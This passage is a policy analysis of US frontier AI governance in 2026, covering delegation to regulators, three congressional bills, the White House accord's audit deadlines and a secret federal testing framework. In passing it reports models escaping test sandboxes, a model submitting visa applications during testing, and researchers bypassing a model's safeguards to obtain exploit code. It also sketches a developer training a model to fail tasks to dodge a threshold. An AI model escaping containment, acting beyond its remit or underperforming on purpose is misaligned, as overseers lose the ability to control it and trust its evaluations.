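Federal agencies can avoid most of these steps by issuing guidance on what an existing law or rule means. Guidance does not bind anyone as a rule does, but companies tend to follow it because the agency that wrote it also enforces the law. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency may reverse such an interpretation without inviting comments. So a regulator, like a company revising its safety framework, has a reason to present a change as interpretation. A court can still cancel the guidance if it decides that it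 is really a rule.

### Loper Bright and the last word

For forty years, federal courts also had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The majority held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new, but ambiguity alone no longer obliges them to accept it.

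The Court left Congress able to give agencies more discretion. A statute can authorise an agency to define a term, or can give the agency a choice by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A reviewing court then decides where the agency's authority ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within those limits.

A few words in a federal AI law could therefore determine who interprets it. Suppose Congress requires developers to test for "severe risks" without defining the term, and the regulator announces that a severe risk is one that could kill a hundred people. A court would decide for itself what "severe risk" means, and could reject the regulator's figure even if it was sensible. If the statute instead said "severe risks, as the regulator defines them by rule", the court would ask whether the figure is within the power Congress granted and whether the regulator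 explained its choice. The second wording also makes updating easier, because the regulator can revise its definition as models change. If the term is left undefined and a court settles its best meaning, the regulator generally needs Congress to change it.

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not bind New York's courts when they read the state's own statute. Those courts often defer to an agency on technical questions but decide for themselves what ordinary statutory words mean.

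### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, first introduced in July. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

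| Proposal | What the text fixes | What it leaves to the regulator | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A system of evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Running the system and deciding when a model is dangerous enough to block | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Whether to approve each model | Independent verification organisations |
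| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Testing before internal or external use, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The safety standards, any limits on the growth of capabilities, and how much human oversight to require | Government evaluators inside the companies |

FRONTIER fixes some definitions in the statute. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, used California's figures for catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July bill also set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million. California's law does not specify how to count violations.

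SAFE delegates the most. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The explicit wording matters because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. A regulator that tried to limit the pace of AI under a general duty to keep models "safe" would probably lose in court.

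Most of SAFE's measures would start after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues, who give a timetable only for SAFE, call 18 months "a very, very long wait". OpenAI's models went from the company's High cybersecurity threshold to its Critical one in about seven months. But 18 months is short for an agency that must hire staff, develop tests and take its rules through public comment. In 2022, when Congress required reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, it allowed up to three and a half years for the final rule.

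### "Severe risk" without a definition

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a mark-up from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examined a blueprint for federal legislation that OpenAI had published on 2 June, before any of the three bills. The blueprint's provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all relied on the term "severe risk", which it never defined, so an employee who reported a danger would not know beforehand whether the law protected the report. Khan expected similar trouble with "critical safety incident", because four years after Congress passed the cyberattack law, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

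Leaving a term undefined can be sensible if somebody has the power and means to define it later. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the missing measurements with AI companies. Khan replied that whoever designs the benchmark for self-improving AI decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral statute that relies on industry-authored benchmarks "is, in effect, an industry regime". Industry would have this influence even if CAISI formally wrote every test.

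OpenAI's blueprint also required CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but gave it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objected that this would make the requirement weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggested a time-limited extension as one alternative. The three later bills would let the government block a model, which addresses part of this criticism.

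### Is delegation a good idea?

Supporters of delegation first argue that self-regulation is weak. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. An agency can employ specialists and use classified intelligence about weapons, which legislators and most companies cannot. It can usually change a rule faster than Congress can change a law, and it must publish its reasons. Zhu found that companies often change their frameworks without clearly announcing it, whereas an agency would be breaking the law if it quietly deleted a safeguard from a binding rule.

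The most serious objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and they hold much of the expertise an agency would need. The agency may not understand the models unless it hires the developers' staff, who may bring the developers' assumptions with them. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules, cooling-off periods, published methods and independent validation, with the public body keeping final authorship. These measures would help, and a company that interprets its own framework has a more direct conflict of interest than a regulator that consults the company.

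The objection that rulemaking is slow is harder to answer, because a company can amend its framework in a day, while a rule that takes two years may describe models nobody uses any more. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, endorsing the July bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" and preferred a competitive market of independent verifiers. But someone still has to decide what the verifiers check, and Khan points out that with so few developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. The better answer is to divide the work by urgency, with emergency powers for immediate dangers, guidance for test methods that change often, and full rulemaking for the thresholds and duties that companies need to plan around.

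Critics also object that unelected officials would decide how much risk the public must accept. Legislators can overrule an agency and courts can review its decisions, whereas no one outside Amazon has such power over the company's reading of "material uplift". But court review favours companies, because a developer facing a costly rule can nearly always sue, while people who think a rule is too lax must show that it causes them a concrete injury. That is difficult when the harm is a small chance of a future catastrophe. A regulator that expects lawsuits mainly from companies has a reason to write weaker rules.

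### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override in a draft, the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful on balance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. None of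 the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

A full override would take interpretation away from the states. California's courts might never decide what OpenAI's disputed sentence required of later models, and New York's office could lose its power to define a reportable incident. Some questions would disappear. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers, so the federal regulator would have had no such clause to interpret. Khan warned of a further gap if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal tests and standards existed. A federal minimum would avoid that gap but allow California, New York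 and the federal government to interpret the same words differently. Developers would then probably follow the strictest interpretation everywhere, or go to court over whether a state's law was stronger than the federal one.

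## The White House accord of 2026: standards settled after signature

On 29 September 2026, while Congress considered its bills, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the accord is not about machines that surpass humans. Its one page of text calls for controls and audits without specifying what either must achieve. The companies set the first deadlines in December, and much of the content is still to come.

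### Four layers of control

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the text, which bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in ways the company did not intend.
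2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The passage on hacking followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord sets no capability thresholds and no level of risk at which a company should hold a model back. The Seoul commitments called for both but did not require an outside auditor or a board committee.

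Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (The White House now lists xAI's owner, SpaceX, as the signatory.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the Seoul commitments. Not signing does not necessarily mean that a company wants less regulation. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which the accord does not include.

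### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike most constitutions, the accord does not provide for anyone to interpret it. Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States was keeping a self-regulatory framework.

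"Morally binding" has no settled legal meaning. A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, which could hurt a business that wants federal contracts or permits. But that risk depends on what the president wants at the time. The White House could overlook a favored company's failure to comply, or penalize a company it dislikes even if that company had done everything it promised.

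Older laws give the accord a little legal force, as they do with OpenAI's voluntary framework in California. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long brought cases against businesses that broke their published privacy promises. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when no auditor had, the FTC could sue. A case against a company that hired a weak or friendly auditor would be much harder to make, because the accord does not define "independent".

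### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced the leaders of a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist.

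The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period therefore ends on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

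Earlier that week, the task force had made its first demand, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. This came after a State Department spokesman revealed that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

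This covers far more than California's reporting duty, which a state official said did not apply even to the Hugging Face hack. But California can seek a civil penalty from a company that fails to report, while the task force cannot fine anyone. Someone also has to decide what counts as "rogue". If an agent given a broad task opens an account on a website without asking, one company might report it and another might regard it as normal behaviour.

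The task force has no evident power to settle such questions or to define the accord's terms. The companies signed before it existed, so they did not agree to accept its interpretations. Its charter could not make them binding either, because federal officials need legal authority to impose duties on private companies, and Congress has not given the task force any. Clayton can tell a company what he thinks "independent" means, and his opinion will probably influence the company, but it is free to disagree. The White House leaves the formal review of compliance to the companies' own boards.

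### The December timetable

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December, the task force's leaders and representatives of the six companies met and agreed on five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can stop a release |
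| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who writes the standards and how strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check whether the company has kept to the accord | What happens if the committee finds a breach, or does not meet |

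Semafor, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding" but said the meeting "adds heft" to it. The dates make some failures easy to see, because on 1 January reporters can ask a company whether it has an auditor and who it is.

The deadlines come in an odd order, though. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards, so an auditor may accept the job without knowing what to check the controls against. A company might even ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work. The standards are also due twelve days before the task force's 120 days run out, so the companies will have settled their own minimum before the government has finished deciding what it wants.

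The wording also changed between September and December. The accord had the companies ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to access in "unexpected ways". Suppose a developer knows from earlier tests that its agents sometimes escape from their sandbox, and runs them again without fixing the problem. Another escape would be unintended but hardly unexpected, so the first wording would cover it and the second arguably would not. The change is probably just loose drafting, but nobody is responsible for deciding which wording applies.

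In September the auditor's role was to assess whether the company's controls worked, but in December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Day-to-day monitoring is normally one of those controls, so an auditor that did it would again be assessing its own work.

### Who writes the minimum standards?

In the White House's wording, the signatories commit to "having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls". It does not specify who writes these standards, but "internal" suggests that each company writes its own. The companies also commit to meeting regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to agree on a common minimum. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum,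 the industry association. That might make a common minimum easier to draft, but the published commitments do not require one.

Separate standards could differ greatly. One company might have staff or software review every session in which its agents use outside systems, while another reviews one session in twenty. If each company sets its own minimum, both have kept their promise. A common minimum would require the companies to agree on a figure, and the accord provides no rule for doing so. If all six have to agree, the figure can be no higher than the most reluctant company will accept. If four can outvote two, the two can ignore the result because the accord is voluntary.

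Even unanimous agreement among the six companies would not be consensus as ISO and IEC define it. Their definition requires an attempt to hear all parties concerned, but the accord gives no part in the meetings to customers, outside researchers or companies whose systems a model might attack. Competitors who agree on common rules may also face antitrust problems, particularly if the rules delay new products. The companies' lawyers may therefore prefer six separate documents unless the government offers some assurance.

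### What the auditors would check

Under the accord, the external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, a weak control can pass. A company that plans to review one session in twenty passes if it does so. One that plans to review every session but misses 5% might fail, although it reviews far more. Strict minimum standards would solve this problem, but only if someone other than the company under audit helped set them.

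Some in the audit industry want rules to fill this gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observed that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN called for rules partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones.

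Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Requiring accreditation would bring it customers and could exclude small research groups that understand the models better. But people who do not sell audits have made similar proposals. For example, Khan's safeguards against the capture of a federal regulator included rules on conflicts of interest. Microsoft, which has its own interests as a developer, wants qualified third parties to assess models and governments to set the standards.

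The case for accreditation is less clear for now. An accrediting body needs to know what a competent auditor can do, and the methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled. If accreditation began now, it would probably favour firms that are good at checking documents and procedures, because examiners know how to test for that. Rules on independence don't have this problem, because a rule that nobody may audit controls they helped to design would work however the science develops.

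The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. METR examines whether Anthropic's models are dangerous, while the outside firm that checks the company's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy looks at procedures, not outcomes. Either could probably satisfy the accord. Desai argues that good assurance needs both kinds of expertise, but a company that wanted an easy audit could choose a compliance review alone.

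The auditors' reports go to the board committee. The accord does not require the company to publish them or send them to the task force, although one of its stated aims is to give customers and the public confidence. Customers and the public would know that an audit had taken place, but not necessarily what it had found. The accord also does not define what makes a board committee independent. Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on the board that oversees the company's compliance.

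### How financial auditing divides the work

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have their accounts audited under a system that gives these tasks to different bodies.

| Task | Accounts of a US listed company | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standards the company must meet | Financial Accounting Standards Board | Probably each company |
| Write the rules for auditors | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Nobody |
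| Choose the auditor | The board's audit committee | The company |
| Inspect the auditor's work | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Nobody |
| Receive the auditor's report | Anyone, in the annual report | The board committee |
| Penalise a breach | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), among others | Nobody |

The accounting profession used to write its own auditing standards and review its own members' work. Congress ended this for listed companies in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that Enron had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the oversight board, which can fine auditors or bar them from the work, and put it under the SEC's supervision. Auditors may no longer keep a client's books or design its financial systems, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Clayton, who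 heads the task force, knows this system well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

Separating these tasks does not guarantee good audits. The company still pays its auditor, and KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean report two weeks before the bank failed in 2023. Financial auditors also work with accounting rules that took decades to develop, and nothing comparable exists for frontier models. But under the accord, one company could write the standard, choose the auditor, define the scope of the audit and keep the report to itself, so even an honest auditor could do little about a weak standard.

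### Speed, and a basis for later law

The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies agreed on dates nine weeks after signing and are due to have auditors four weeks after that, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. The administration also prefers cooperation on principle. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Clayton promised to prevent overregulation that stifles innovation. Companies may also admit more to officials who cannot fine them.

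The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Two of the three bills in Congress would rely on independent verification organisations, and a year of voluntary audits would show legislators which methods work. But the signatories and officials disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

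A common standard could acquire some legal force even without an act of Congress. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what others in the industry do. A developer that fell below a minimum its five main rivals observed would have to explain why. The standard could also protect companies that met it, since they could argue that they had taken the usual care, but that defence does not always work. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most owners did not supply them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

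Against these advantages, a company loses little by breaking the accord, and nobody outside the company can rule that it has done so. The administration that might apply pressure has ties to the signatories. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to federal records cited by The Straits Times. The donation is a reason to want an interpreter who does not depend on the president, though it does not show that officials will be lenient. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and audits they cannot read are unlikely to reassure them.

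The accord would be much more useful if the companies published their minimum standards in January. Outsiders could then compare the six texts, auditors could criticise the weakest, and Congress could copy the strongest. Nothing obliges them to publish, and the administration has not set a good example. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised a separate framework for testing models in August without releasing it.

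## Federal model testing: secret thresholds and export controls

In August 2026, the White House finished a testing framework and kept it secret. The framework carries out an executive order of 2 June, which invites but does not require developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

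### What the executive order set up

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, but does not need their agreement. The order doesn't define the term, so a developer has to ask the government to find out whether its next model qualifies.

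The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a forum post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. If the partners get the model two weeks before the public, the government could receive it 44 days before the public does.

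The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 60 days or treated a rival more leniently.

The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would escape review if it were bad at hacking. AInauten's *Scoop*, summarising a report by Axios, says the framework also excludes open models. This exclusion is strange because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

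CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, seemed the natural choice to run such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Under the order, CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers, but giving it the decision also made the threshold classified. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

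### A framework that only participants may read

The White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials went over it with companies on 4 August. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), precautions during the review include keeping the models in high-security environments, letting only a few employees use them, and logging in detail who does. These rules protect the developers' secrets but do not show where the threshold lies.

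Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as revealing the framework "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the programme's legal authority and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

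On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office relied on exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents. It also said it could not separate out any part for release, which is hard to believe of a document that presumably contains deadlines and contact points as well as secrets. A judge can inspect the records privately and order the government to release them, so the refusal may not be final.

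### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

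At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, but this cooperation did not prevent the directive.

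Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including rivals' models and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the code was poor evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous. But Anthropic also considered Fable without its safeguards better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. An official who knew that one bypass worked, but not how many others might, had some reason to stop access before investigating.

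Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

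Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including looking for security risks and addressing them. The company also publicly promised the government early access to future models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Together, these commitments go beyond what the executive order calls for.

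### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. Instead, on 26 June, it offered the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government asked for the limited release after seeing the model's capabilities, and that OpenAI gave the government the companies' names. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

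OpenAI was following a testing framework that was still five weeks from completion. It had judged GPT-5.6 to be below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its Preparedness Framework allowed a release with suitable safeguards. The government therefore held the model to a stricter standard than OpenAI's published one, without disclosing what that standard was.

### The legal power behind the order

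Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce regularly sends such letters about semiconductors bound for China. The public saw the text of Anthropic's letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows licence requirements where goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered people with no apparent link to those services, such as a Canadian accountant.

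Commerce's reading that using a model counts as exporting it also looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code. Commerce advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over such access. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, so access gradually gives away the technology. But its regulations exclude compiled software from the relevant rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

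### What a company can appeal

A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence or appeal to the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security. The order normally stays in force during the appeal. In an appeal, Anthropic would have been asking the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule his superior, Lutnick, who had signed the letter. Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

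Companies have less recourse in court against export controls than against ordinary agency rules, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company forced to sell wind farms on security grounds had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic might have claimed the same right, but it would have had to sue the officials whose approval it needed.

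One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, did sue. On 23 June it asked a court to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. An 18-day order can take a product off the market worldwide and end before any judge has ruled on it. OpenAI had even less to appeal, since it had only agreed to a request.

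Ignoring an export order is much riskier than ignoring a safety framework. A wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Why the voluntary programme works like a compulsory one

The administration could not lawfully have required permits for new models without authority from Congress, as Just Security argued when the order came out. But a company deciding whether to cooperate has to consider everything the government might do, including things the executive order does not mention. Let *C* be the cost of cooperating, *L* the loss if the government forces the model off the market, and *p* the chance that it does so after a refusal. Refusing makes commercial sense only if

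*C* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a month's delay costs a company $50 million and a forced withdrawal costs $1 billion. The company should then cooperate unless it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is below 5%. After 12 June, few developers could be confident that the chance was that low. Officials did not need to threaten anyone. They also did not need a strong legal case, because most of the loss would come before a court could rule.

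Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, similarly argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the other side of politics. However, two episodes in one month are limited evidence of a permanent system, and nobody outside the process knows whether a company has since refused a request without consequences. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

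Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had quarrelled over military uses of Claude. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic was not the only target, as Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a compulsory order three days after its own. The difference may reflect the risks or the timing of the Amazon report, but outsiders can't rule out favouritism without published criteria.

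### Should the threshold be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep some of the detail secret. Suppose the NSA tests models on 200 hacking tasks and covers any model that completes at least 120. If it published the tasks, a developer could train its model on them, and the score would no longer measure general ability. If it published the pass mark, a developer whose model completed 123 could train it to fail four of those and fall below the mark. Published tasks might also show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about and which it has overlooked.

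But these reasons do not justify withholding the whole framework. The White House shares it with the companies that have the most to gain from gaming it, and withholds it from researchers and smaller competitors. Semafor observed that drug approvals and car safety tests do not use secret methods, and suspected that officials had little to hide yet because the science was so new. If so, secrecy mainly keeps the public from learning how unfinished the rules are.

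Published criteria would let a developer plan a launch, let its competitors check that officials applied the same test to everyone, and give a court a standard for reviewing a decision. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June arrangements an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Because the criteria are secret and most of the companies' staff have no security clearance, an engineer might have to fix a model without being allowed to know why it failed.

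The government could publish some parts of the standard and keep others secret.

| Part of the standard | Risk of publishing it | Cost of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, by when, and how to appeal | Almost none | Nobody can tell whether officials followed the procedure |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Low | Officials can favour friends without anyone noticing |
| The general abilities tested | Low, since developers already publish similar lists | Developers do not know what to prepare for |
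| The pass mark | Developers may aim just below it | Developers cannot predict whether a model is covered |
| The test tasks | Developers can train on them, and attackers can study them | Outside scientists cannot check whether the tests are any good |

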